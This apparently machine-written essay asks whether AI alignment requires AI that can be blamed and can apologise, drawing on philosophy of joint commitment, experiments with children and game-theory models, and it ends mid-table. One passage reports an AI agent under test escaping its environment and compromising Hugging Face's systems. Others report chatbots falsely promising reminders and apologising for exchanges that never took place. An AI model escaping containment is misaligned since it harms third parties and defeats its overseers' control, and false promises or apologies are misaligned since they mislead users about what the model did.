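# Does AI Alignment Require AI That Can Take Part in Blame and Apology?

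## The question and the argument behind it

People who cooperate hold one another to account. They make promises, complain when someone breaks one, and expect an explanation, an apology, or some attempt to put things right. Some of the philosophers and psychologists who have studied this practice take it to be the core of human morality. AI systems now write promises and apologies too, which raises the questions of whether they can take part in the practice and whether an AI system could be aligned if nobody could hold it to account. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend and with due regard for people's interests.

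### A missed reminder

On Monday a woman asks an AI agent to remind her on Thursday at nine to renew her parking permit. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. The agent replies that it will remind her. No reminder comes, the permit lapses, and she gets a $60 fine. When she complains, the agent writes that it is sorry, that it should have reminded her, and that it won't happen again.

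Things like this do happen. In *AI suggested it could send reminders, but it doesn’t have that feature*, a thread on the Brave web browser's forum, the browser's assistant offers to remind a user in six weeks to dig up a hyacinth bulb. When the user is surprised that it has a reminder system, the assistant admits that it has none and apologises "for the overreach". Contributors to *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, on OpenAI's forum, describe a chatbot that kept promising to return with finished work. One of them had been relying on it to make up for memory problems. A missing feature explains some of these failures, but it need not explain the woman's. *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025) reported that ChatGPT gained scheduled reminders in January 2025. So suppose her agent had the tool, wrote that it would use it, and didn't.

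Suppose a colleague, instead of the agent, tells her on Monday that he will remind her. He forgets, and afterwards he says exactly what the agent wrote. How does his case differ from the agent's?

By complaining, she tells the colleague that he owed her something, and he can answer that claim. He may have a justification (she had mentioned selling the car, so the reminder seemed pointless) or an excuse (he spent Thursday morning in hospital). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a justification shows that the conduct was not at fault, while an excuse admits the fault and blocks the blame. If he has neither, he can apologise, and he might offer to pay half the fine. The apology binds him, and she can quote it back to him next time. If he keeps forgetting, people in the office will stop asking him for things and think a little less of him, and he will probably mind.

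It is much less clear what is behind the agent's apology. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, the writer reproaches the chatbot for urging a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. The chatbot apologises, although no such conversation took place. The woman's agent will also have no record of the fine in its next conversation with her, unless someone has given it a memory.

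Engineers could fix much of this. They could give the agent a memory, make it check its logs before it apologises, and raise its success rate until it misses one reminder in a hundred thousand. The company could refund the $60. The woman would then have a far better assistant than her colleague. Would she still be missing something, and would it matter for alignment?

### Accountability and its neighbours

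Mutual accountability is a relation in which people are accountable *to* each other. Each party may make demands of the other, object when they are not met, and expect an answer. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Stephen Darwall, a philosopher who has written at length on this relation, describes a person who has received ten guns in exchange for a promise of ten pounds of butter. That person has a good reason to deliver the butter, but the supplier of the guns also has the authority to demand it.

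Blame is a negative reaction to a person over something they did or failed to do. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, count not only open anger as blame but also unspoken resentment and calmly unfriending someone on social media. In an apology, a person admits a wrong as their own, regrets it and undertakes to do better. A bank's recorded phone message expressing regret for a delay has the wording of an apology but almost none of this content. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, call that a rote apology.

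Much writing on AI uses a more institutional notion of accountability. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This fits a company answering to a regulator, and also the colleague answering to the woman. But it describes accountability in only one direction, while the woman and her colleague are accountable to each other, because he could equally well complain about her.

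Causing a harm does not make something accountable for it. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of its test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions. The agent plainly caused the damage, but DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that saying a model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, since people had set the task, loosened the system's refusals and relied on containment that failed. Pursuing a goal does not make something accountable either. Toddlers and many animals act on something like beliefs and desires, as Altehenger and Menges note, and it remains an open question whether blaming them makes sense.

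Legal liability settles who must pay or face a penalty. If the company refunds the woman's $60, it has met a liability, but the agent hasn't answered for anything. DeBardeleben argues that liability gives organisations a reason to prevent harm, and affects the model only through what those organisations decide to do with it. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes accountability between two parties from legal liability and from the accountability of developers.

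Accountability also differs from reliability. A kitchen timer that never fails is reliable but isn't accountable to anyone, and a colleague can be accountable despite being forgetful and unreliable. People confuse the two partly because "accountable" can mean several things. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues that computers are more accountable than humans because people can watch everything a computer does and reprogram it at the first sign of trouble. That is a real advantage, but it is a form of control, which doesn't require anyone who could answer a complaint. DeBardeleben calls the same corrections engineering feedback because they give the system no personal stake in what happens next.

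### The argument

The case for thinking that alignment has something to do with blame and apology comes down to four premises.

1. Human moral cooperation depends on mutual accountability.
2. Mutual accountability requires parties whom others can blame, and who can answer and make amends.
3. AI systems cannot be such parties.
4. An AI system is aligned only if it can be a party to moral cooperation.

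The best-known psychological statement of premises (1) and (2) comes from Michael Tomasello, who studies children and great apes. In *The moral psychology of obligation* (2020), he writes that when someone breaks an obligation, the other party typically protests, and the one who broke it apologizes, offers an excuse or feels guilty. He builds on Darwall and P. F. Strawson, and reports Darwall's view that pets and young infants are not part of this practice because they lack the abilities it requires.

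*AI and the second person standpoint*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports (3) about as directly as any source. It says that resentment aimed at an AI system is incoherent or, at best, metaphorical. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason: nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse.

Premise (4) is harder to find stated explicitly. The closest claim is in *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. Hadfield (2025) argues that human groups keep their members in line through shared and constantly shifting judgments about what is acceptable, and that AI agents that join those groups should align with those judgments. Hadfield therefore wants agents that can work out what a group approves of and what it punishes. This is weaker than (4), because an agent could predict punishment perfectly even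 if it made no sense to punish that agent. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* offers a possible way to get from Hadfield's view to (4). It argues that being held accountable takes a capacity to adhere to norms, whereas AI engineers currently aim at behaviour that conforms to them. Someone who thinks mere conformity is too shallow to count as alignment is already some way towards accepting (4).

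Premises (1), (2) and (4) together imply that an aligned system must be able to answer for what it does and make amends, because it must be able to take part in moral cooperation, which depends on mutual accountability, which in turn requires parties who can do both. That is a demanding requirement for designers, who would have to build an agent that can answer for the missed reminder. If premise (3) is also true, nobody can build such an agent, and alignment is impossible no matter how reliably the agent sends reminders. Anyone who thinks alignment is possible has to reject at least one premise or show that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

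How bad the conclusion is depends on what "cannot" means in (3). The LessWrong essay describes what current AI lacks, which would mean only that no current system is aligned. Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that better engineering or regulation cannot remove the obstacles. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats it as an open research problem whether artificial agents could give accounts, demand them from others and use the process to improve how they function.

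Premise (2) can also be read in more than one way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which is about the people who put agents to work, distinguishes answerability, the obligation to explain and justify, from blameworthiness, which means being a fitting target of resentment and similar attitudes. If mutual accountability requires only answerability, defenders of (3) have to show why the explanations AI agents routinely produce don't count as answers. If it also requires blameworthiness, (3) is easier to defend, but defenders of (2) then have to show that cooperating parties must be fitting targets of resentment.

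The argument has a gap between premise (1), which is about cooperation among humans, and premise (4), which is about moral cooperation but doesn't specify the participants. An AI system that takes part in moral cooperation will be cooperating with humans. The argument therefore works only if cooperation between humans and AI depends on mutual accountability as cooperation among humans does, and none of the four premises establishes this. Hadfield takes this step explicitly, moving from how human groups work to how AI systems should fit into them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt it in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. In human relationships of care, each side responds to the other's needs, but on their account an AI system has no needs that bear on its own welfare. If the relationships differ that much, the norms for cooperation between humans and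 AI may differ too.

Some arrangements fall in between. Lange and colleagues propose that AI agents hold *users* to account, for instance by becoming more distant with an abusive user or by refusing a harmful request. This does not require that the user be able to blame the agent in return. People also already get along with partners they would never expect to apologize, as a shepherd does with a dog or a parent with a baby. The hidden step is the assumption that the agent that forgot the parking permit is relevantly like the colleague, and that assumption needs an argument.

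### Three senses of "need"

The claim that alignment needs AI that can take part in blame and apology could mean that this ability is part of what alignment is, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. An agent that never missed a reminder, but could not have answered for missing one, would then not be aligned, by definition.

Whether that is plausible depends on the definition, and there are several in use. The glossary of Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find at least three concepts at work:

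- Under what they call Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. The flawless reminder agent passes, and there is nothing more to ask.
- Takeover Avoidance is about whether a system optimises for undesirable effects in the world, which an agent could avoid without being answerable to anyone.
- Social Judiciousness asks whether a system, in the setting where people use it, creates or worsens undesirable social trends. It measures the system against an outside moral standard, and someone could try to write accountability into that standard.

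A definition of alignment that mentions due regard for people's interests leaves open a similar possibility. If due regard for the woman includes recognising that she is entitled to complain, answerability may be part of what alignment means.

A person could also mean that accountability is a causal means to alignment, and that AI systems will not in fact come to behave well without it. Lange and colleagues write that accountability mechanisms "are needed in human-AI agent relationships to ensure alignment", although they have the accountability of users in mind. Unlike a definition, this kind of claim can be tested against evidence. If nothing else would produce alignment, (3) again puts it out of reach, this time as a matter of fact. If training and outside monitoring would also work, (3) rules out only one of several ways to achieve it. DeBardeleben holds that a system can be well aligned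 without being accountable. On this view, the deployment needs both alignment and accountability, and the surrounding institution has to supply the accountability.

The weakest claim is that accountability is useful. *Designing for Accountable Agents* lists learning, trust, transparency and better future behaviour as broader purposes of accountability, and an agent that could accurately explain why Thursday's reminder failed would presumably be easier to correct. But useful things can be optional, so if "need" means only that accountability is useful, the "only if" in (4) is too strong, and an AI system that can never truly apologise for a missed reminder could still be aligned.

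## Joint commitment, and how children come to hold partners to it

Much of the evidence for premise (1), that human moral cooperation depends on mutual accountability, comes from small children. A three-year-old who has agreed to play a game with someone treats that person differently from someone who happens to be playing nearby. Philosophers' accounts of what happens when two people agree to do something together help explain why psychologists find this interesting.

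### Two people on a walk

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's best-known example is two people out walking together. Suppose the woman with the parking permit and her colleague go for a walk round the park at lunchtime. Halfway round, he speeds up without a word and leaves her behind. She can call after him and ask what he thinks he is doing. If he were a stranger who happened to be walking beside her at the same speed, she would have no right to complain.

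Gilbert explains the difference with the idea of joint commitment. Two or more people make a joint commitment together, it binds each of them to the others, and none of them can cancel it alone. Her commentary on Tomasello's article on obligation starts with personal decisions. Someone who decides to walk round the park has committed himself, in the sense that he makes a mistake (though not a moral one) if he then simply doesn't go. His decision also rules out some reasons for not going, such as not feeling much like it when the time comes. But he made the decision alone and can change it alone. In a joint commitment, two people together commit both of themselves as one.

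To make such a commitment, each person has to express readiness for it, and it has to be out in the open between them that both have done so. Asking "Shall we walk round the park?" and answering "Sure" is enough. From then on, each must act as if representing a single body with that goal, which on a walk means keeping roughly the same pace and waiting at the gate. Ending the commitment also requires each person to express readiness to end it, so the colleague can't cancel the walk just by deciding to. He has to say something like "I need to get back, do you mind?", and she has to agree.

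This also explains why she has the standing to tell him off. Standing is the authority a particular person has to make a demand, to blame, or to release someone from a promise. The two of them imposed the commitment on themselves together, so when he strides off he violates something that she, unlike a passer-by, helped to create. Gilbert argues for this partly by elimination. People rebuke each other over such things even when neither morality nor self-interest is clearly at stake, and she thinks it is hard to explain where their standing comes from if not from joint commitment.

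On Gilbert's account, owing someone an action just means that this person has the standing to demand it, which is different from being morally required to do it. Two people who agree to rob a shop owe each other their part in the robbery, and either can reproach the other for not turning up, even though it would be morally wrong for either to take part. This kind of mutual accountability can hold a gang together as well as a charity, so an account of *moral* cooperation has to add something to it.

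Michael Bratman, another philosopher of shared action, thinks that people can act together with much less. *Shared Intentionality and the Cooperative Evolutionary Hypothesis* (Satne and Salice, 2020) lists his conditions for two people, Jones and Jane, to build a house together. Each intends that they build it together, without coercion and partly because the other intends it too. Each also intends that their plans for building it fit together. They respond to each other as they work and are ready to help each other, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their readiness to help lasts only as long as they are pursuing the goal.

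This list doesn't include owing. In his commentary on Tomasello, Bratman describes a child playing ball with an adult. The child can give the adult the ball because she thinks they are playing together and that this requires her to do so, without ever thinking that she owes it to him. Bratman's walkers would keep pace because each wants a walk that takes two people. If the colleague lost interest halfway round, the woman's complaint would need some further basis, such as an assurance he had given her.

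The difference matters a lot for AI. Engineers are already trying to build software whose plans fit with a user's plans and change when the user's do. If acting together requires only this, people could act together with AI agents without either owing the other anything.

### How "we" puts pressure on "me"

Tomasello wants a psychological account that begins with Bratman's kind of cooperation and ends with Gilbert's. He claims that the feeling of obligation is pressure that "we" put on "me", which he writes as "we > me".

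Joint commitment starts with two people working towards something that neither can get alone. Each has a role, and the standards for a role apply to whoever fills it. If the task is pulling a rope together, for example, whoever holds one end has to pull. Children come to see that they and their partner could swap roles, and that the partner is like them in that respect and deserves as much as they do. If the partner then complains, the child can hear the complaint as coming from a partnership she belongs to, and accept it as fair. Eventually she makes the complaint to herself, feeling it as obligation beforehand or as guilt afterwards. Tomasello distinguishes this concern with what "we" will think, by standards the child shares, from worry about what "they" will think, which he regards as strategic.

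On Tomasello's account, children begin to hold partners to a joint commitment at around age three, at first only the partner they are with at the time. Between three and five, they begin to identify with a group that includes people they have never met, and to treat its norms as partly their own. In experiments he cites, children enforced a merely conventional norm only on members of their own group, but objected to anyone, in the group or not, harming a group member. Five-year-olds who had made up the rules of a new game together insisted that newcomers follow those rules. Tomasello tells a parallel story about early humans, in which they needed partners to get food and their protests gave a bad partner the chance to improve before everyone found other partners. His claim about children could be true even if that story were false.

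### What the children did

The earliest signs come before the second birthday. Felix Warneken, Tomasello and colleagues gave children of 18 to 24 months tasks that take two people, such as pulling opposite ends of a tube to get at the stickers inside, and had the adult partner stop taking part. The children beckoned and encouraged the adult to start again, and in a later experiment children did so even when they knew they could manage alone. Satne and Salice point out that the children in these studies also protested if the adult stopped after the task had succeeded, and often wanted to do it all again. They take this to count against Bratman, since people who only wanted the stickers would have no reason to go on. Bratman could answer that the children wanted the game itself. Either way, a toddler can want a game to continue without thinking that anyone has broken an agreement.

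Better evidence comes from comparing children who have made a commitment with children doing much the same thing without one. Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues did this in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. An adult either agreed with the child to play a game together or joined the child's game unasked, and then stopped playing. The three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her to start again, significantly more often if they had agreed to play together. The agreement made no difference for the two-year-olds.

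A second study in the same paper made the child the one who leaves. As Tomasello describes it, an adult and a three-year-old agreed to play together, and a more exciting game then lured the child away. Most of the three-year-olds acknowledged that they were breaking off. Some asked ("I'll go over there now, OK?"), some apologised, some just announced it, and others hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult. They did none of this if they had been playing with the adult without an agreement, and two-year-olds did not do it in the way three-year-olds did.

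Tomasello thinks this may be the strongest evidence. A child who prefers the second game will go to it, and one who feels sorry for the adult may stay, but asking permission to leave makes most sense if the child thinks the adult has a say, as the other party does on Gilbert's account. In a related experiment, the partner was the one who left. If the partner asked permission or gave notice, the children accepted it and waited longer for the partner to return than if the partner just walked off.

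Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, studied what children do for a partner while a joint commitment lasts. Three-year-olds either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet, or assembled their own puzzle while the puppet assembled another. Children who had made the commitment were more likely to stop and wait for the puppet on their way to fetch something, to help it without being asked, and to take over its role when necessary. The two groups showed no clear difference on at least one other measure.

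The partner in that study was a puppet, which cannot owe anyone anything, though the children presumably treated it as a character with a mind. Still, the study suggests that people can believe they are committed to a partner that cannot be committed in return. Adults who feel they would be letting a chatbot down by closing the window may be doing something similar.

Tomasello summarises several other experiments that test whether children keep a commitment when it is no longer in their interest. In one, by Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2012), two three-year-olds worked towards a joint goal, and one of them could get at a reward first, seemingly by accident. That child tended to keep working until the other had a reward too. Children did this far less often when the other child lacked a reward but the two had not been working together. In another, by Kachel and Tomasello (2019), an adult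 got pairs of three-year-olds to agree to do something together, and then one of them was offered a bribe, a more rewarding activity that would benefit only that child. Children who had agreed resisted the bribe more often than children who were just playing side by side. An explicit agreement also produced a stronger sense of obligation than an implicit one.

Kachel and colleagues (2018) studied how children of about three protest when a partner fails to play an agreed role. The children objected in general terms, saying things like "One must pull on the rope" rather than "I don't like that", as a merely annoyed child might. They did not object if the partner failed out of ignorance. So children of this age already accept one of the ordinary excuses, which they would be unlikely to do if they were only reacting to a disappointing result.

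Of these results, the closest to making amends comes from an experiment by Amrisha Vaish and colleagues (2016), in which children more or less accidentally ruined something their play partner had made. The children went to a lot of trouble to put it right, which Tomasello takes as a sign of guilt.

### The chimpanzee comparisons

Tomasello sets many of these findings beside experiments that put chimpanzees in similar situations.

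| Situation | Children | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Working with a partner or alone, for the same reward | Three-year-olds mostly choose the partner | Mostly choose to work alone |
| The partner stops cooperating | Toddlers try to get the partner going again | Ignore the partner and try alone |
| Another individual has no reward yet | Three-year-olds persist much more often for a partner than for a non-partner | Persist equally rarely for both |
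| Two partners pull in a board with food in the middle | Three-year-olds divide it more or less equally almost every time | The dominant one typically takes everything, and cooperation breaks down |
| Luck gives one partner more than the other | The lucky three-year-old evens it out about three-quarters of the time, but almost never without collaboration | Let the other take food equally often with and without collaboration |

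The pattern is striking, but its cause is less clear. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, point out that comparative psychologists have tended to compare human infants and children with juvenile or adult apes, so the groups differ in age as well as species. Some researchers also dispute the basic finding. According to an entry on shared intentionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their comparative studies suggest that great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans, may make joint commitments and have norms. The entry replies that it would then be unclear why apes have not produced anything like human culture.

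Wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, and one commentator, Kaufmann, argues that they have a shared goal and separate roles, like football players. Tomasello answers that something can have a role without understanding it, as a stream does in an ecosystem. He adds that human hunters give each other weapons, clear trails for one another and carry each other's children, while nobody has reported chimpanzees giving each other any help during a hunt.

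If he is right about the chimpanzees, they cooperate in a limited way without reproaches, excuses or apologies, so premise (1) can only be about human cooperation. The experiments with children show that accountability accompanies this kind of cooperation from an early age, which is some reason to think that the cooperation depends on it. But none of the experiments removed the protests to see whether the children would keep cooperating.

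### Other ways to read the children

Tomasello argues that sympathy for a partner does not explain how much children share. He admits that agreeing to play with someone may make a child like that person more, and that this could explain why children resist temptation and share more. But in the experiment where luck gave one child more, the lucky child handed over just enough to make the shares equal. In another, children who had worked together turned down unequal splits whichever child they favoured, though a merely sympathetic child should be pleased to see a partner do well. Five-year-olds were also content with a smaller share if they had agreed beforehand to settle it by rolling a die. Sympathy also poorly explains why a child would tell a partner off or ask permission to leave.

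This seems convincing as far as it goes, but it means that the case rests mostly on protest, leave-taking and equal shares. Waiting for the puppet and turning down the bribe are easier to explain by sympathy, though that leaves open why the word "OK" alone should make a child more sympathetic.

Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis raise a deeper version of the worry in their commentary on Tomasello. They argue that concern for others is present from the start, in the affection between babies and their caregivers, and that obligation grows out of it. Seeing that a partner is my equal, they say, doesn't explain why I should feel obliged to her. Moll and colleagues likewise note that babies of two or three months smile and coo at people and get upset when someone's face doesn't respond to them. They would call this already relating to someone as a "you", although babies don't demand an explanation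 from a parent who let them fall.

Tomasello answers that mothers in almost every mammal species care devotedly for their young without, as far as anyone knows, any sense of obligation on either side. He thinks of obligation as a separate check on what a person already wants to do, including what they want to do out of affection. This is a good reason to think that care isn't enough for obligation, but it doesn't show that obligation could develop without care. If Carpendale and Lewis are right that it couldn't, then something that kept all its agreements but cared for nobody would lack what obligation develops from.

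Manners alone don't easily explain why the children said things like "Sorry, but I'm going over there now." Adults work hard to teach small children to say sorry and to ask before they leave the table, so the phrase might be a formula, but the children used it after an agreement and not after ordinary play with an adult. To do that by rote, they would need to have learned a rule specific to agreements, and a child who has learned that rule already understands a good part of what Tomasello says children understand. Manners also don't account well for a wordless anxious look, which isn't a formula, or for turning down a bribe, which requires a bigger sacrifice than saying a polite word.

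Obedience is harder to rule out, because adults set up most of these commitments. Typically, an adult says "Why don't you guys X together, OK?" and the children say "OK". A child who then refuses the bribe may be honoring the commitment to the other child or just doing what a grown-up asked. The five-year-olds who enforced rules they had made up themselves were not relying on an adult's authority, so obedience can't be the whole explanation at that age. The question seems more open for three-year-olds.

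Karen Bartsch's commentary on Tomasello describes a study of two children, Abe and Sarah, recorded at home from age two and a half to five. It covered 1,333 conversations in which the children or the adults with them used words like "good", "wrong" and "mean". Both children started more of these conversations than the adults did, and they used the words most often to give reasons and ask for them. "I asked you so you should have done it", Abe complained at three, which doesn't sound like something his parents had taught him to say. But about half of Sarah's moral conversations concerned obedience and punishment, while Abe's most common topic was people's feelings and welfare. A study of two children can't settle much, but this one suggests that children may develop a sense of obligation in rather different ways.

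Conformity is a problem mainly for the second step, from partners to groups. Carpendale and Lewis object that children in Tomasello's account adopt their culture's norms without evaluating them. That would leave out people who feel morally obliged to defy their culture, such as Greta Thunberg. Tomasello agrees with much of this, and says that people form a moral identity by working out what to do when demands conflict. He also cites an experiment in which five-year-olds watched three other children treat a needy child callously, and many still helped the child. Stronger evidence comes from another study, in which children protested when someone broke a rule after agreeing to it, but not when someone who had never agreed did the same thing. I would expect a child who only wanted everyone to behave alike to object in both cases.

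Moll and colleagues accept that studies point to an early preference for one's own group, but doubt that three-year-olds have a clear idea of who is in their group or tie norms to a particular culture. They suggest that a girl whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato learns the right way to do it without necessarily thinking of it as *our* way rather than other people's. If so, children move from commitments with partners to group norms later than Tomasello says, or in a different way, but this doesn't affect the results about partners.

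The samples are a more serious limitation. Tomasello says that nobody can consider his account universally valid while the only rich data across childhood come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Evidence from other societies suggests that children share in similar ways when they are young and diverge in middle childhood, which fits his two steps, but there is very little such evidence for children under three.

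Even among adults, promises work differently across cultures. In her commentary, Andrea Bender reports a comparison of Germany, China and Tonga. In Tonga, a promise of the form "if you do this for me, I'll do that for you" put pressure on the listener to help and weakened the speaker's obligation to deliver. Emma Buchtel adds that people from Confucian heritage cultures more often associate an obligation to help with positive emotions, which fits badly with the idea that obligation is essentially coercive. So designers who want an AI agent to treat commitments as people do will have to decide which people's practices it should follow.

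### What makes an agreement binding?

Suppose the children do feel bound. Bratman asks what binds them. Playing together produces only a weak "we", in which each player does what the game requires. To get the strong "we", in which players owe each other something, Tomasello adds a joint commitment, which Bratman takes to be a web of assurances. But then the obligation seems to come from the assurances, which people can give, even insincerely, without acting together. Another philosopher, Philip Pettit, describes a dilemma. If joint action is Bratman's thin kind, obligation appears without explanation, and if it is Gilbert's richer kind, obligation was there from the beginning.

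Tomasello replies that commitment comes in degrees. In one experiment, a child and an adult were collecting small rewards when a large one became available that they could only get together. The adult looked excitedly at the child and then at the large reward, but made no explicit proposal. The children went for it, and if the adult then slacked off, they quite often scolded the adult. Explicitly saying "Let's work together" and "Okay" creates a stronger commitment, partly because neither partner can then claim not to have known that the other was counting on them.

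This makes the step from weak to strong less mysterious, but it doesn't quite answer Bratman, because an excited look may itself be a small assurance. Which of them is right matters in the case of the woman's AI agent, which never shared a project with her in any rich sense but did produce the words "I will remind you". If assurances create the obligation, then whether the agent had one depends on whether those words were an assurance.

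Darwall's objection goes further. He welcomes the experiments, but argues in his commentary on Tomasello that agreements bind people only because there is already a moral requirement to keep them. He offers two reasons:

- Agreeing to something can only obligate you if it would have been wrong to force you into it without your agreement. If the colleague were entitled to drag the woman round the park, her "Sure" would add nothing. The wrongness of forcing her can't come from a partnership that doesn't exist yet.
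- Children who split rewards equally have surely not negotiated this beforehand. They presuppose that partners have an equal claim, and this equality is a moral one, which would hold even if one of them had contributed more or could play both roles and the other could not.

For Darwall, the "we" whose demands count is an ideal community of everyone who can hold themselves and others to account. No actual group can create obligations just by making demands.

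Tomasello partly agrees, since his own group "we" includes anyone who would be one of us, not just a list of members. But he doesn't understand what Darwall means by saying that the sense of obligation is psychological while obligation itself is not. He also accepts that no explanation of obligation, scientific or otherwise, can establish what anyone ought to do.

That last concession seems to settle most of the disagreement, because Tomasello explains how people come to feel bound, while Darwall asks when they are right to feel that way. Gilbert's two robbers might feel the full pressure of "we" on "me", and it would still be wrong of them to rob the shop. Tomasello's account of development can still be true if Darwall is right, but it supports fewer moral conclusions. An AI agent that kept every agreement it made would still have to respect some demands it had never agreed to, beginning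 with the demand not to coerce or deceive people into agreeing.

### Shared agency and artificial agents

Tomasello has since written about AI directly, proposing in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) that people who want to make AI models more human-like could benefit from studying how biological agents evolved. He argues that animals on the line leading to humans acted through a series of qualitatively different architectures, each more complex than the last, and that humans then formed shared agencies that they coordinate through language. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) describes the basic design of such agents as a feedback control system, which pursues goals, makes informed decisions about how to reach them and monitors how well it is doing.

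The proposal is about being *human-like*, which is different from being aligned. Someone could accept all of it and still think that a reminder agent is better without shared agency, or that human-likeness makes a system less safe. Humans coordinate shared agencies through language, but it doesn't follow that anything that produces language can join one. In his account, agents were already complex before language came to serve them. The proposal does support the modest idea that shared agency has an architecture, which researchers could study and perhaps try to copy.

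Tomasello's article on obligation suggests what a copy would need. He writes that partners come to owe each other things because what happens to each depends on the other. He asks whether we would owe invading Martians an apology for failing to cooperate with them, and evidently thinks not, although we might feel sorry for them. The woman depended on the agent for her parking permit, but the agent did not depend on her for anything. On this theory, they would owe each other things only if they depended on each other, and giving the agent a better memory or better manners would not be enough.

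## Why blame, guilt and apology may have evolved

Evolutionary theorists can use models to test whether cooperation survives when part of the practice of blame and apology is removed, which is hard to do with children. They set up a population of simple players, let the more successful strategies spread, and compare what happens with and without revenge, forgiveness or apology. The models can't establish what early humans did, but they show what apologies would have to be like for the practice to last.

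### Leaving a bad partner or improving one

Someone with an uncooperative partner can leave and find a more cooperative one, which biologists call partner choice. They can also try to change how the partner behaves, for instance by protest or punishment, which is called partner control. The woman whose colleague forgot to remind her about her parking permit could ask somebody else next time, or she could tell him off and see whether he improves.

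Tomasello uses both in his account of how obligation evolved. At some point, he argues, a change in the food supply forced early humans to collaborate or starve. Everyone needed good partners and had to be seen as one, because a person nobody would work with would starve. Other species control their partners mainly by punishing them. Humans, he thinks, added protest, in which one partner lets the other know that something is wrong and leaves her to put it right, with an implied threat to leave if she doesn't. If the protest works, the protester keeps a partner who already knows the job, and the offender stays in the partnership. By apologising, she lets the protester know that there is no need to leave.

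Tomasello thinks both processes later expanded to whole groups. As tribes formed, people had to get along with members they had never met. Someone who tells off a stranger for breaking a norm is then exercising partner control on the group's behalf, backed by the threat of exclusion.

Three-year-olds contribute little to foraging but already protest and take leave politely, which is hard to explain if these skills evolved through foraging. Tomasello and González-Cabrera suggested in 2017 that the basic skills for sharing attention and feelings first evolved in infants, because human mothers relied on other adults to help raise their children and babies who could charm those adults got more care. Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, objects that sharing attention requires some grasp of what another person thinks about one's own thoughts.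 On Planer's reading, Tomasello and González-Cabrera assume that other great apes can already do this, and there is little evidence that they can. Planer proposes instead that the skills evolved in adults who foraged together, and that shared childcare later caused them to develop at an earlier age. Either order would fit what the children did in the experiments.

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain fairness mainly by partner choice. Suppose two people are equally good at collecting honey, and either could easily team up with someone else. If one insists on keeping 70% of the honey, the other can leave for somebody who asks for only 60%, and a third person can attract that partner by asking for 55%. Someone who regularly settles for 40% gets less than they could get with another partner. The split therefore settles at equal shares, or, if one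 person brings more effort or skill, at shares that reflect this.

Partner choice doesn't require anyone to complain or apologise, but on its own it works badly when accidents happen. A careless partner and a greedy one may look the same, so someone who leaves after every lapse will lose a lot of good partners. That is a serious loss when only three people live within a day's walk, though it matters little when there are plenty of others.

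The two accounts are less opposed than they look. Baumard and colleagues distinguish why humans have morality from how moral judgment works in people's minds. Partner choice could explain the first, while a feeling of obligation is part of the second. Tomasello cites them in his own account of partner choice. Warneken raises a harder problem in *From partner choice to equity*. He thinks the theory doesn't fully explain what is specific to human morality, and argues that human fairness typically puts a needy person's welfare ahead of merit. Partner choice gives people no obvious reason to do this, since someone in need often has little to offer.

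### One mistake between two players

The standard tool for studying these questions is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. In the version the political scientist Robert Axelrod used for his computer tournaments, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). In a single game, two players who care only about their own scores will both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

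If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make cooperation depend on what the other did before. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments in the 1980s. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the second tournament's original programs working again and reran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns.

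Its weakness is accidents. Suppose the woman and her colleague both play tit for tat, and he defects by mistake in round 3 (C stands for cooperating and D for defecting):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His move | C | C | D (by mistake) | C | D | C |
| Her move | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| His points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Her points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

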